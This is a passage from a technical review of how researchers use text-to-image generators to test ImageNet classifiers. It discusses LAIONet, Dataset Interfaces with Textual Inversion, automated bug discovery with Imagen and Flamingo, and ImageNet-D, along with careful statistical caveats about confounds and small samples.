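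*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) offers a much larger comparison. Shirali and Hardt searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for ImageNet's classes. They kept an image if its caption contained one of the class's names and resembled the class's WordNet definition. The definition check should exclude most images that match a different sense of the name, such as naval officers for the butterfly class "admiral". The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes. It suits the comparison especially well because Stable Diffusion was trained on images from the LAION collections.

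Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet's validation photographs, and most of the highly accurate ones lost at least 10. CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 points. The same pattern appears in Bansal and Grover's table, where the ImageNet classifiers fall and CLIP holds steady, so that pattern is not evidence of anything peculiar to generated images. (CLIP may have an unfair advantage in both tests. Shirali and Hardt used CLIP's text network to choose their images, and they acknowledge the problem.)

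They attribute the drop to ImageNet's workers, who looked at each picture before accepting it and so favoured typical views. LAIONet's images were selected by caption, without this step. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images are significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and these are the classes in which the classifiers do poorly.

Greater diversity doesn't explain well why Bansal and Grover's images are harder to classify, even though they too were included on the basis of text alone. Bansal and Grover measured diversity as one minus the average CLIP similarity between images of the same class. The text-prompted images scored 0.26 and the photographs 0.30, so the generated images were less varied than ImageNet's and yet harder. They must differ from the photographs in some other way, and the renditions and misread names are obvious candidates.

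### Generators from 2024 onwards

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022. There seems to be no comparable test, with standard 1,000-class classifiers and a full set of prompted images, for Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, Qwen-Image or OpenAI's GPT image models. Some researchers already rely on classifiers to identify what is in images from these newer models. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which presents a way to remove chosen concepts from FLUX.1's output, uses a ResNet-50 to check whether an object is gone.

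*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The paper mainly studies training on generated images, but it also trains a ResNet-50 on 100,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and tests it on the generated ones. It reports that synthetic images have become "increasingly easy for real-trained models to classify".

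The prompts were either bare class names or class names followed by a detailed caption, with no requests for tattoos or origami. Because every generator received the same kinds of prompts, the trend must come from the generators. Newer models follow prompts more closely, which should mean fewer out-of-class images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also observe that these models tend to put the object clearly in the centre of the frame against a plain or blurred background. Both changes help a classifier. However, unlike a standard ImageNet classifier, their network chooses among 200 classes instead of 1,000, so it has fewer chances to confuse similar ones.

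*GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) used still newer generators (FLUX.2, HunyuanImage 3.0 and an updated Qwen-Image) on a far simpler task. Its 60,000 images cover the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs of things like ships, frogs and trucks. The prompts asked for photorealistic pictures with a single main subject, and a fifth of them added difficulties such as an unusual view or a partly hidden object.

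Without any training on generated images, ResNet-152 scored 97.7% on the real photographs and 95.6% on the generated ones. Swin-Base, a transformer, fell from 98.8% to 96.9%, while ResNet-50 fell further, from 93.7% to 84.7%. ResNet-50 was one of seven networks with weights made specifically for CIFAR-10, all of which lost between 7 and 9 points. Eight others started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on CIFAR-10, and seven of those lost about 2 to 4 points. The same difference appeared within the DenseNet family, where DenseNet-169, with CIFAR-10 weights, lost 8.1 points and DenseNet-201, with ImageNet weights, lost 1.9.

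Pretraining on ImageNet therefore seems to help with these generators' images, although the two groups may also differ in how they process such small images. Khan and colleagues shrank every image from 512 to 32 pixels across, which removes nearly all fine texture. If FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image leaves traces in that texture that would confuse a full-resolution ImageNet classifier, this test could not have detected them.

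## Generated objects that differ from those in ImageNet

A generated object can also be of the right kind, in a photographic style, and still differ from ImageNet's in a way that invalidates a test. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues at MIT (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 2% of the resulting images correctly.

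Stable Diffusion's plates were nearly always empty, even when the prompt was just "a photo of a plate", whereas ImageNet's plates usually hold food. This difference, and not just the grass, may explain why classifiers almost never recognised generated plates on grass. A Bing image search for a plate with utensils also returned mostly empty plates, so the problem isn't limited to generators.

Vendrow and colleagues then generated a second set of images with a method that imitates ImageNet's plates. ResNet-50 scored 90% on these when the scene was unchanged and 75% when the plates were in grass. On empty plates made with the same method, its accuracy was 6%.

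This is a confounding shift, an unintended difference from the training images that accompanies the difference under test. In the first test, grass appears to lower accuracy by 88 points from the 90% baseline, but in the matched images it lowers accuracy by only 15. Emptiness alone lowers accuracy by 84 points, enough to explain nearly all of the original failure.

ResNet-50 also did badly on Stable Diffusion's plates when the prompt didn't mention grass, so a simple control comparing the two prompts would have shown that something other than grass caused most of the problem. The control could not have measured the effect of grass, however, because the classifier already failed on nearly every image and its accuracy could hardly fall further. Measuring that effect requires plates that the classifier recognises when the prompt doesn't mention grass.

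The drop from 90% to 6% is far too large to be chance, but the drop from 90% to 75% is less certain. The paper doesn't give the number of plate images behind each percentage. If it was 50, as in the same team's benchmark, the 95% interval for the smaller drop would run from about zero to 30 points.

Vendrow and colleagues also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass. They did this because a generator might draw empty plates oddly, and the 6% could then partly reflect bad images. They show ResNet-50's prediction under each photograph but report no accuracy, so the photographs illustrate the effect of leaving a plate empty but don't measure its size.

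### Why ImageNet's plates hold food

Vendrow and colleagues treat the food as a tendency of ImageNet's photographs, but it probably comes from the label's meaning. WordNet gives each of its many senses of "plate" its own number. ImageNet's class is 07579787, according to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024). DanNet, a Danish wordnet with links to the English one, links the tableware to 03959485. ImageNet's number lies among the entries for meals, between the numbers DanNet links to for a banquet (07578093) and an hors d'oeuvre (07582277). The sense of "plate" that belongs there is a main course served on a plate, as in "vegetable plate".

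So ImageNet's "plate" is almost certainly a meal, and workers who followed the definition had good reason to reject an empty plate. *Towards Bottom-Up Analysis of Social Food* (2016) had already made use of this to clean up a collection of social-media pictures with food hashtags. It kept only the pictures that VGGNet, an older ImageNet network, labelled "plate", and nearly all of those contained food.

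On this reading, the 6% score on empty plates is like the score a good classifier would get on toy kites. The generator drew what the English word means, but ImageNet has no class for a plate without food. The food is then part of the object. It would be a spurious correlation (a feature that goes with a class in training without being part of the object) only if "plate" meant the tableware alone.

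The classifier has a real weakness all the same. Anyone who installs it to find plates, going by the English name of the output, will lose them as soon as the diners have finished. Nor is it dependable on plates that do hold food. Besides the drop in the grass, Vendrow and colleagues report a large loss of accuracy on matched images of a plate with blueberries, which no person would find hard to recognise. (Blueberries are arguably not a main course, but it seems unlikely that the training photographs drew so fine a line.)

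### How Textual Inversion learns a class

A text prompt can't always specify an object as it appears in ImageNet. Vendrow and colleagues give the example of plates, for which even a long description may leave out the typical camera angle or the style of the crockery. Their other examples include arch bridges, whose columns differed between ImageNet and Stable Diffusion's pictures, and a type of wolf.

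They used Textual Inversion, which *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) had introduced for a different purpose. Gal and colleagues wanted to let users show a generator three to five pictures of, say, their own teapot and then ask for that teapot in new scenes.

To generate an image, the program's text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. It then combines these vectors into the signal that steers the image network. Textual Inversion adds one made-up word, usually written S\*, to the table and searches for a vector that makes the word mean what the example pictures show.

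The search starts from the vector of a rough description, such as "cat". Each step then goes as follows:

1. The program takes one of the example pictures, compresses it with the autoencoder and adds a random amount of noise.
2. It fills a neutral sentence with the new word, for instance "A photo of S\*".
3. The image network receives the noisy picture and the sentence and predicts the noise.
4. The program compares the prediction with the noise it actually added, and changes the vector of S\* slightly so that the error shrinks.

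In symbols, the learned vector is

v\* = argmin over v of E ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c(v))‖²

where ε is the added noise, z the noisy compressed picture, t the noise level, c(v) the encoded sentence when S\* has the vector v, and ε̂ the network's prediction. E stands for the average over pictures, sentences, noise and noise levels. This is the same error that the generator minimised in its original training. The difference is that all of the generator's weights, including those of the text encoder, stay frozen, and only v changes.

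The example pictures for the plate class show meals. A vector that represents an empty dish would give the network little help with the noise covering a piece of fish, so the search moves towards one that represents a dish with food on it. The search should also work for "admiral" and "kite", since their example pictures show a butterfly and a bird, even though both names have other meanings.

Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 such steps for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using the class's training photographs. They call the result ImageNet\* and have released all 1,000 learned words. The prompt for a golden retriever on a beach is "a photo of a S\* on the beach", with the golden retriever's word in place of S\*. Their general term for this kind of tool is a dataset interface. Given a dataset and a requested change, it returns images of a chosen class that show the change and otherwise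 look like the dataset.

Because the generator is frozen, the new word can only produce things the generator can already draw, even if no English phrase would produce them. Vendrow and colleagues mention an alternative, DreamBooth, which retrains the generator's weights. It can capture an unfamiliar object better but may damage the generator's existing abilities, such as drawing a beach.

A class also varies much more than a single object such as a teapot. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, and one vector has to represent all of them. The vector will probably capture what most of the photographs share, so a rare variety of the object may be missing from the generated images.

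### Filtering by CLIP similarity

Stable Diffusion's images sometimes lack the object or the requested change, so Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to compare each image with two captions. For a dog on a beach, the captions would be "a photo of a dog" and "a photo on the beach". They kept an image only if it reached a minimum similarity with both.

They set the cutoff for the object separately for each class, at the 20th percentile of the similarities between the class caption and that class's validation photographs. This is more sensible than Bansal and Grover's fixed cutoff because it is lower for classes whose names CLIP matches poorly. But a filter that checks for a plate doesn't detect whether the plate is empty.

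There were no real photographs to compare with for the requested change, so Vendrow and colleagues looked at a few images around each of several percentiles and chose the lowest percentile at which all the images showed the change.

The test was designed so that 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs would pass, but 92.6% of the unshifted ImageNet\* images passed. ImageNet\* images therefore fit their class names better than ImageNet's own photographs do. This suggests that they don't match ImageNet perfectly and lean towards typical, easily named views. Strong guidance would have this effect.

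The team generated 50,000 images for each of 23 shifts, or 50 per class. The table groups the shifts by kind of change and shows what share of the images passed both filters.

| Kind of change | Share of images kept |
|---|---|
| Background | grass 80.3%, rocks 76.6%, forest 67.3%, road 64.5%, beach 62.9%, water 60.1% |
| Weather | snow 73.2%, fog 59.3%, rain 48.3% |
| Lighting | bright sunlight 89.9%, studio lighting 66.6%, dusk 61.9%, night 61.1% |
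| Colour of the object | red 59.6%, blue 59.1%, green 51.3%, yellow 43.3%, orange 41.0% |
| Second object | flower 61.9%, person 29.9% |
| Style | oil painting 67.2%, pencil sketch 61.8%, embroidery 33.0% |

Three in five images remain for "in the water", and fewer than one in three for "person and a". The losses also vary by class, and the harder shifts leave some classes with no images. Vendrow and colleagues therefore count a class only if at least five of its images remain. They average the accuracy over those classes and compare it with the accuracy on unshifted images of the same classes. This makes the comparison fair within each shift, but two shifts may cover different sets of classes. A shift loses the classes for which its images are hard to generate, so it may look milder than it is.

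### What the crowd workers checked

The team also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the images. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with a single label, either a class such as "golden retriever" or a change such as "in the snow", and selected every image that matched it. Five workers judged each grid. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it.

The study covered unshifted images and images with five changes (night, blue, beach, snow and sketch). Workers selected ImageNet\* images more often than Bing images, both as showing the class and as showing the change. Images retrieved from LAION showed the requested change about as often as ImageNet\* images did, but they more often lacked the object. The CLIP filter raised the selection frequencies of ImageNet\* images for both the class and the change.

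This is decent evidence that the images contain what the prompts describe, but it doesn't test the method's main claim, that the images match ImageNet in everything else. A worker looking for plates will select an empty one, so Stable Diffusion's original plates might also have passed. The study also didn't include images generated from plain class-name prompts, so we can't tell how much Textual Inversion improved on them. The evidence for the match is mainly side-by-side pictures and the 90% score on plates.

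### Impact and slope

Vendrow and colleagues tested a large collection of ImageNet models on 23 shifts to measure how much each shift harms performance and whether better models are less affected. They describe each shift by two numbers.

The absolute impact is the average drop in accuracy. Write A(f, base) for the accuracy of model f on unshifted ImageNet\* images and A(f, s) for its accuracy under shift s. With M models,

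I(s) = (1/M) · Σ [A(f, base) − A(f, s)]

For the second number, they plot each model as a point, with A(f, base) on the horizontal axis and A(f, s) on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line. The line's slope, m, measures how much accuracy under the shift rises for each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy.

Two shifts can have the same impact and very different slopes. As a made-up example, take two models that score 70% and 90% on unshifted images. Under one shift they score 54% and 74%, and under another 56% and 72%. The impact is 16 points both times. The slope is 1 in the first case, so the better model keeps its whole lead. In the second it is 0.8, and the drop grows from 14 points for the weaker model to 18 for the stronger one. In general, a model with ordinary accuracy x has an expected drop of

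I + (1 − m)(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average ordinary accuracy of all the models. If m is below 1, progress on ordinary images widens the gap.

Both measures start from generated images, unlike Bansal and Grover's comparison with photographs. Anything that makes ImageNet\* images generally easier or harder to classify than photographs affects both sides of each comparison and should largely cancel out. The benchmark is therefore better suited to studying the effect of snow or dusk than to testing whether generated images as such confuse a classifier.

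The "in the water" and "studio lighting" shifts had similar impacts, but "in the water" had a higher slope. In general, lighting changes had lower slopes than background changes, and changes to the object's attributes, such as making it red, fell in between. Pencil sketches and embroidery were far from all the other shifts in both impact and slope.

### Why better models gain less under unusual lighting

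Vendrow and colleagues report the difference between lighting and backgrounds but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that changing the background leaves the object unchanged. A model that has learned to rely on the dog and ignore the lawn behind it will do better both on ordinary photographs and on images of dogs on a beach, so the two accuracies rise together. Lighting changes the object's own colours, contrast and shadows. Learning to separate objects from their surroundings would help little with that, and if photographs taken at dusk are rare in every model's training data, a stronger model will have trained on no more of them than a weaker one.

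Dim light can also remove information. Many ImageNet classes differ only in details such as a terrier's coat, and stronger models gain much of their lead on these classes. If a share h of the images is too dark for any model to classify, accuracy falls from A to about (1 − h)A, so the slope is 1 − h. The second shift in the made-up example is this case with h = 0.2.

This explanation doesn't fit studio lighting, which usually makes an object clearer, but a fault in the images would explain the result. By the same arithmetic, if a share q of the images were out of class, the slope would fall to about 1 − q. A prompt for studio lighting might well produce a picture of lamps and backdrops. The CLIP filter should catch most of these, but crowd workers never judged the studio lighting images, so the filter was the only check on them.

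Human accuracy on the same images would help separate these explanations. If people named the objects as easily at dusk as in daylight, neither darkness nor missing objects could explain the low slope, and the cause would lie in the models. Without human data, the slopes show that higher ordinary accuracy helps less under some prompts than others, but not how much of this is due to lighting as a camera would record it.

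### What matching to ImageNet can hide

Matched images share ImageNet's characteristics, good and bad, including the preference for typical views that Shirali and Hardt described. Prompting a generator with a word learned from such pictures will produce more like them. The 90% on matched plates therefore measures accuracy on the kind of plate the classifier was trained on, and accuracy on plates that people photograph in daily life could be much lower.

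Labelling errors in ImageNet can also carry over to the generated images. If most of the training photographs for "kit fox" show cubs of other fox species, like the pictures in *Bugs in the Data*, the learned word will stand for fox cubs and the generator will draw them. The classifier will label them "kit fox", and the benchmark will count this as correct. This is convenient for a study of snow or grass, because differences in what the label means no longer affect the results. But a high baseline doesn't show that the classifier can recognise actual kit foxes.

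Kisel and colleagues list classes whose training photographs differ from their evaluation photographs. Vendrow and colleagues learned each word from the training photographs but set the CLIP cutoff with the validation photographs, so in these classes the filter may discard generated images that resemble the training photographs.

The learned word may also encode an object's usual surroundings. If nearly all pictures of a fish show an angler holding it, encoding the angler helps to predict the noise, and the word can come to mean "fish with angler". A prompt for the fish in a forest then produces the fish with an angler in a forest. The CLIP filter would accept this image because it contains both the fish and the trees, and the measured effect of the forest would be small partly because the angler, the most familiar cue, is still there. ImageNet\* can still test for this, but only if someone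 prompts for the fish without the angler.

The unmatched prompt in the plate experiment revealed the classifier's trouble with empty plates because it led Stable Diffusion to generate them, and ImageNet's photographs seldom show them. With the matched images alone, accuracy would have been 90% on ordinary plates and 75% on plates in the grass, and the researchers would have had no reason to investigate. Vendrow and colleagues found a similar weakness in the "stage" class, where accuracy fell sharply on matched images of an empty stage with no audience. A researcher who starts from matched images has to guess such weaknesses in advance and write a description to test each one.

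## Finding which descriptions cause errors

At DeepMind, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal automated much of this guesswork in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022). Their program generates a very large number of pictures of one class, picks out those that a classifier gets wrong, and describes what they have in common. It then generates new pictures from that description to check whether errors become more frequent.

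### From errors to captions and back

The program combines Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, with Flamingo, a DeepMind model that writes captions. For the class "fly" it works as follows:

1. Imagen generates pictures from the plain prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share on which the classifier fails is the baseline failure rate.
2. The program sorts the failures by the label the classifier gave them. Within each label, it groups pictures with similar features, in the hope that each group has a single cause.
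3. Flamingo describes the pictures in a group, following three example captions that cover the subject, its position and the background. Every caption has to begin with the plain prompt, so it always names the right class. The program then builds one caption for the group, adding at each step the sentence that best fits all its pictures.
4. Imagen generates new pictures from this caption, and the program measures the failure rate again.
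5. The program looks for a shorter caption that works about as well, by testing each sentence separately with the plain prompt and then dropping adjectives.

In the paper's example, the long caption mentions a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and green surroundings. The short version is "it is on a flower".

Write y for the class, z for the description and f(x) for the classifier's label for picture x. A description counts as a discovered failure if

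P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

For one particular wrong label t, the condition is

P(f(x) = t | z, y) > P(f(x) = t | y)

Both probabilities are meant to describe pictures in the real world, but the program can only estimate them from Imagen's pictures.

The fourth step tests whether a feature described in the captions causes errors or is just common among past errors. If most pictures of flies have a blurred background, most of the failures will too, and a caption will mention it. If the blur doesn't cause the errors, new pictures generated with a blurred background will not have a higher failure rate.

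The word in brackets comes from WordNet's hierarchy of terms. It should prevent many of the mix-ups described earlier, since a prompt for "kite" would also include a word for a kind of bird.

### What counts as a failure

Wiles and colleagues count only serious errors. According to their appendix, the classifier fails if none of its top three labels is the correct class or a class with the same parent, the category directly above it in WordNet. They accept "spiny lobster" or "king crab" for a crayfish, but not "bee" for a fly, because the two classes have different parents even though both are insects.

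The paper's main text words the rule differently from the appendix and could be read as counting a failure whenever any of the first three labels falls outside the parent category. That reading would produce far more failures than the paper reports, so the appendix is probably right. Either way, the paper's rates can't be compared with ordinary error rates such as those Bansal and Grover report.

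### Flies, crayfish and Persian cats

The main experiment tested a ResNet-50 on three classes chosen at random. For each class, Wiles and colleagues picked one wrong label by hand and generated pictures until the classifier had given that label to 20 of them. For plain Persian cats and the label "snow leopard", this took 9.1 million pictures.

| Class | Added description | Any failure | Chosen wrong label |
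|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | none | 0.48% | bee, 0.0014% |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 4.11% | bee, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | none | 0.93% | chainlink fence, 0.00047% |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 6.31% | chainlink fence, 1.73% |
| Persian cat | none | 0.11% | snow leopard, 0.00022% |
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.64% | snow leopard, 0.0032% |

The paper reports that "bee" errors rose by a factor of 497. With 20 errors in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 270 to 920, so the effect is certainly real. But the factor is large mainly because the baseline error rate is tiny. Fewer than one fly in 100 was labelled "bee" even on a flower.

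The chosen labels also account for only part of the increase in failures. "Bee" makes up less than a fifth of the failures for flies on flowers, and "chainlink fence" makes up just over a quarter of those for crayfish in nets. ResNet-50 also predicted "honeycomb", "window screen" and "spider web" for the crayfish. "Snow leopard" accounts for about one in 200 failures for cats on green backgrounds. The usual mistake for a plain Persian cat was "lynx", and Wiles and colleagues observe that confusions with wild animals became more common when the cat was outdoors.

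They repeated the fly and crayfish tests ten times each, counting only the classifier's top prediction. The average rate of "bee" errors on flowers was 0.58%, close to the original 0.72%. In both tests, the difference from the plain prompt was highly significant.

For comparison, Wiles and colleagues report that ResNet-50 fails on 8% of ImageNet's own photographs of flies, 18% of those of crayfish and 16% of those of Persian cats. These rates are far higher than those for the plain prompts. They suggest that Imagen produces more typical pictures than ImageNet contains, which is consistent with the effect of strong guidance. But part of the gap may come from the scoring, because they don't state whether they applied the same lenient rule to the photographs. Still, a failure rate below 1% on plain prompts suggests that pictures don't confuse a classifier merely because they are generated.

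The program found 36 more pairs of a class and a wrong label. A jeep parked in the snow was labeled a snowplow in 17.86% of pictures, up from 0.30%. Many of these rates equal five divided by a multiple of four (17.86% is 5/28), so each is probably based on about five errors. With so few errors, the true rate for the jeep could be anywhere from 6% to 37%.

Several of the 36 descriptions change the object rather than its surroundings. ResNet-50 labelled 42% of images of white, fluffy feather boas "Maltese dog" and most images of white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball". These are real errors, but they have little to do with misleading backgrounds.

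### Other generators and real photographs

To test whether these errors were specific to Imagen, Wiles and colleagues generated 30 pictures per prompt with DALL-E 2. ResNet-50 labelled none of the plain flies "bee" but nine of the flies on flowers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the description to the crayfish prompt raised the number of pictures labelled "chainlink fence" from zero to four. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from four to 16 for the crayfish but only from one to two for the fly.

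The effect has the same direction each time, but its size depends heavily on the generator. Nine in 30 is about 40 times Imagen's rate for "bee". ResNet-50 also recognised only 18 of DALL-E 2's 30 plain flies, so DALL-E 2's flies seem to have been hard for it to classify even without a flower.

The check on real photographs was just as small, with 30 Google Image Search results for each query. "Bee" errors rose from zero for "fly" to two for "fly on flower", and "chainlink fence" errors rose from zero for "crayfish" to four for "crayfish in net". Differences this small could arise by chance, especially the first.

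A larger check tested five ResNet-50 networks on the first 100 search results for each query in the 36 further pairs. In 30 of the pairs, no network made the expected error with either query, perhaps because 100 pictures are too few to reveal a rare error. The error rate rose in the other six. The networks labeled robins "hummingbird" 1.1% of the time, and 10.3% when the query asked for a bird in flight. They labeled lighthouses "submarine" 0.4% of the time, and 2.7% when the query specified a small island, a difference of two or three pictures. Since the program downloaded the results automatically, some may not have shown the right object.

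So the robin result probably holds for real photographs, and the crayfish result may well hold too. The photographs provide almost no further evidence for the fly result, the best known of these examples.

### Is it the flower or the fly?

Wiles and colleagues attribute the fly errors to a spurious correlation the classifier has learned between flowers and bees. Comparing the captions "a fly" and "a fly on a flower" shows that the extra words cause errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the flower, because those words can change everything in the picture, including the insect.

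Imagen might have drawn bees instead of flies. To check its reliability, Wiles and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 200 classes. They found that 3.95% did not show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from the wrong WordNet family. These rates are low enough for most purposes, but both are higher than the 0.72% error rate in question. If Imagen drew a bee in one of every 140 pictures of a fly on a flower, that would be enough to explain the errors, and the check did not cover this prompt.

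Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly test with two stronger classifiers, the vision transformers ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/8. ViT-B/32 answered "bee" for 0.023% of the flies on flowers, and ViT-B/8 did so for 0.0027%, about 1/270 of ResNet-50's rate. The pictures that ResNet-50 labelled "bee" are therefore unlikely to show actual bees, since the stronger classifiers would have labelled most of those "bee" too. Both transformers still made the error more often with the flower than without it, ViT-B/32 by a factor of 114 and ViT-B/8 by a factor of 13.5.

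The remaining possibility is that the images show flies that look like bees. Most insects photographed on flowers are probably bees, so a generator trained on such pictures might give a fly on a flower some fur or yellow stripes. A strong classifier could still recognise it as a fly even if ResNet-50 could not. Other generators also get such distinguishing features wrong. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's fiddler crabs generally look like crabs but lack the single enlarged claw that marks the males.

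The generator might even have drawn the fly correctly. Hoverflies are flies that often visit flowers, and many have stripes like a bee's. An accurate picture of "a fly on a flower" may therefore show a more bee-like insect than a picture of "a fly", whether the picture is generated or comes from a Google search. In that case, the flower would be correlated with the error but wouldn't cause it.

ImageNet's labels could add to the confusion. *Bugs in the Data* found that 52% of the validation images for "leaf beetle" were mislabeled, mostly because they showed other beetles on leaves. It gives no figure for flies or bees, but if ImageNet's workers accepted some hoverflies as bees, ResNet-50 would have learned the same mistake.

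The crayfish example avoids this problem. No crayfish looks like a chain-link fence, so the net must be causing the label. The net itself resembles a fence and is not just a background that often appears with fences. Wiles and colleagues describe the error as a failure to tell which object is the main subject. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how much of the crayfish is visible behind the net.

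They offer another kind of evidence for spurious correlations. For each of three errors by a vision transformer, they retrieved the ten training photographs most similar to the generated image, as measured by the transformer's features. The transformer had labelled one generated picture of a mushroom "snail". All ten retrieved photographs showed snails, with human skin and grass that were missing from the closest mushroom photographs.

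The neighbours were snails, but this is weak evidence because the network computes its label from the same features. The shared hand and grass are more informative, but they come from three examples, and any other feature the photographs share could also be the cause. Determining the cause would require images of the same insect with and without the flower, or at least an entomologist to sort the generated flies.

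### Two large sets of failures

Wiles and colleagues also used the method to build test sets. They used Flamingo to caption the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A, generated up to 1,000 pictures per caption, and kept only those that a given classifier got wrong. This produced 12,332 pictures for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

Most of these errors recurred in networks trained the same way from a different random start. A second ResNet-50 failed on 78% of the first set, and a second ViT-B/16 failed on 77% of the other. Networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet still failed on 39% to 61%. Both sets were somewhat closer to ImageNet's photographs, with FIDs of 48.3 and 53.9, than ImageNet-A was, with an FID of 56.6.

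Keeping only the failures, as ImageNet-D later did too, also increases the share of images in which the generator drew the wrong thing. If 1.45% of the generated images show the wrong thing, and the classifier fails on all of these but on only 3% of the valid ones, then about a third of the collected failures are wrong images. Other classifiers will be marked wrong on them as well. The figures of 78% and 77% may therefore partly reflect Imagen's errors.

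Wiles and colleagues retrained the vision transformer after adding four-fifths of its failures to the training data. Its accuracy on the remaining fifth rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only half a percentage point. As with the network that Bansal and Grover trained on generated images, this result limits how many of the failures could be due to random mistakes by the generator, here to about 12%, but it doesn't limit consistent mistakes. When prompted for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, for example, Imagen produced a picture with a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

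### Errors that the search misses

The program can find only failures that turn up among pictures from a plain prompt, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a classifier has no weakness. For Persian cats, the program found a description with a green background, which had a total failure rate of 0.64%. When Wiles and colleagues tried their own description, a cat walking in the snow, the rate was 8.15%, and "snow leopard" errors were five times as common.

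The generator's biases also distort the rates. Wiles and colleagues inspected 100 of Imagen's plain crayfish images and found that 9% showed blue crayfish, a colour they estimate occurs in one in 10,000 real crayfish. A failure that depends on blue crayfish would therefore look far more important than it is. Captions also sometimes omit the cause of a failure. In one picture, a person could easily see the reason for the label "chainlink fence", but the caption mentioned only features of the crayfish, such as its colour and antennae, so new pictures generated from it would lack the cause.

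In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) address the coverage problem by listing the properties to test in advance and writing them into the prompt. Five colours, five backgrounds and four body types give 100 kinds of car. Every kind made up at least 0.5% of the 40,000 pictures generated from prompts that named these properties, while the rarest kind made up less than 0.01% of the 40,000 pictures of just "a car".

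They combined viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background into 18,720 possible descriptions of minivans and tested 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three properties appeared at least once. For one description, a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, a ViT-B/16 classified 300 of 1,000 pictures as "snowplow". Changing any one of the properties alone did not cause errors. A search that tests single sentences, like the last step of Wiles and colleagues' program, could easily miss a combination like this.

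Metzen and colleagues also used a second classifier to check the generated pictures. VGG16 labelled 25% of the orange minivans "snowplow", but ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, gave that label to only 1%, so nearly all of them must have looked like minivans. The networks also labelled six to eight of 16 matching real photographs from LAION "snowplow". These photographs are better evidence than the two flies, although there is no comparison set of real minivans in ordinary surroundings.

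### Methods from 2025 and 2026

It is hard to measure how often a search finds the true cause of a real classifier's errors, because nobody knows that cause in advance. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 test models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. Their program uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to propose a property that affects a model's scores. It then uses FLUX.1 to generate pictures with and without that property, and revises the proposal if the scores for the two sets don't differ enough.

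The program's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from earlier methods did. The program found both properties for four of the five models that required them together, but for only one of the five where either was enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the generated pictures and on the language model's existing biases. Even when a prediction is correct, the generator may also have changed the object.

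Other methods start from existing pictures. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes an earlier one, Bias-to-Text, which captions the images a classifier gets right and wrong, then extracts keywords from each group. This avoids the generator's mistakes, but it can only show that a word such as "flower" is associated with errors, because it never adds or removes the flower to test its effect.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, combine the two approaches for models that answer questions about images. They steer an image generator towards pictures that make such a model report an object that isn't there, then use those pictures to retrieve real photographs with the same effect. For 380 objects and three models, they collected about 950,000 photographs in more than 19,000 groups. The fly result lacks this kind of confirmation from real photographs, though *DASH* concerns a different type of model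 and a different error.

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also searches for errors in the generators. It looks for the simplest descriptions that text-to-image models fail to draw correctly, and reports over 247,000 groups of such errors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. It links these failures to a shortage of matching training images. An ImageNet classifier is also likely to have been trained on few images that match rare descriptions, so a search for the classifier's weaknesses will often lead to prompts that the generator handles badly.

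## ImageNet-D, a test set of images that models get wrong

Wiles and colleagues built each of their two failure sets from the errors of a single classifier. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) made a public benchmark, *ImageNet-D*, in much the same way, but used several classifiers to select the images and people to check them. The ImageNet classifiers they tested on it scored between 7% and 15%. These low scores depend heavily on the selection, since a CLIP model had scored about 95% on the pool the images came from.

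### From 61,811 combinations to 4,835 pictures

Zhang and colleagues started with the 113 object classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken under controlled conditions. They paired each class with 547 nuisances, or properties that should not change the label: 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from the Broden dataset. They then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", "a knitted backpack" or "a backpack made of leather". Each prompt changes one property, and the class it names becomes the picture's label.

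This gives 61,811 combinations. The team doesn't state in the paper how many pictures they generated for each, but they later trained a network on 111,098 pictures that the classifiers used for selection had recognised. The pool must therefore have held more than 115,000 pictures, and the final 4,835 make up at most about 4% of it.

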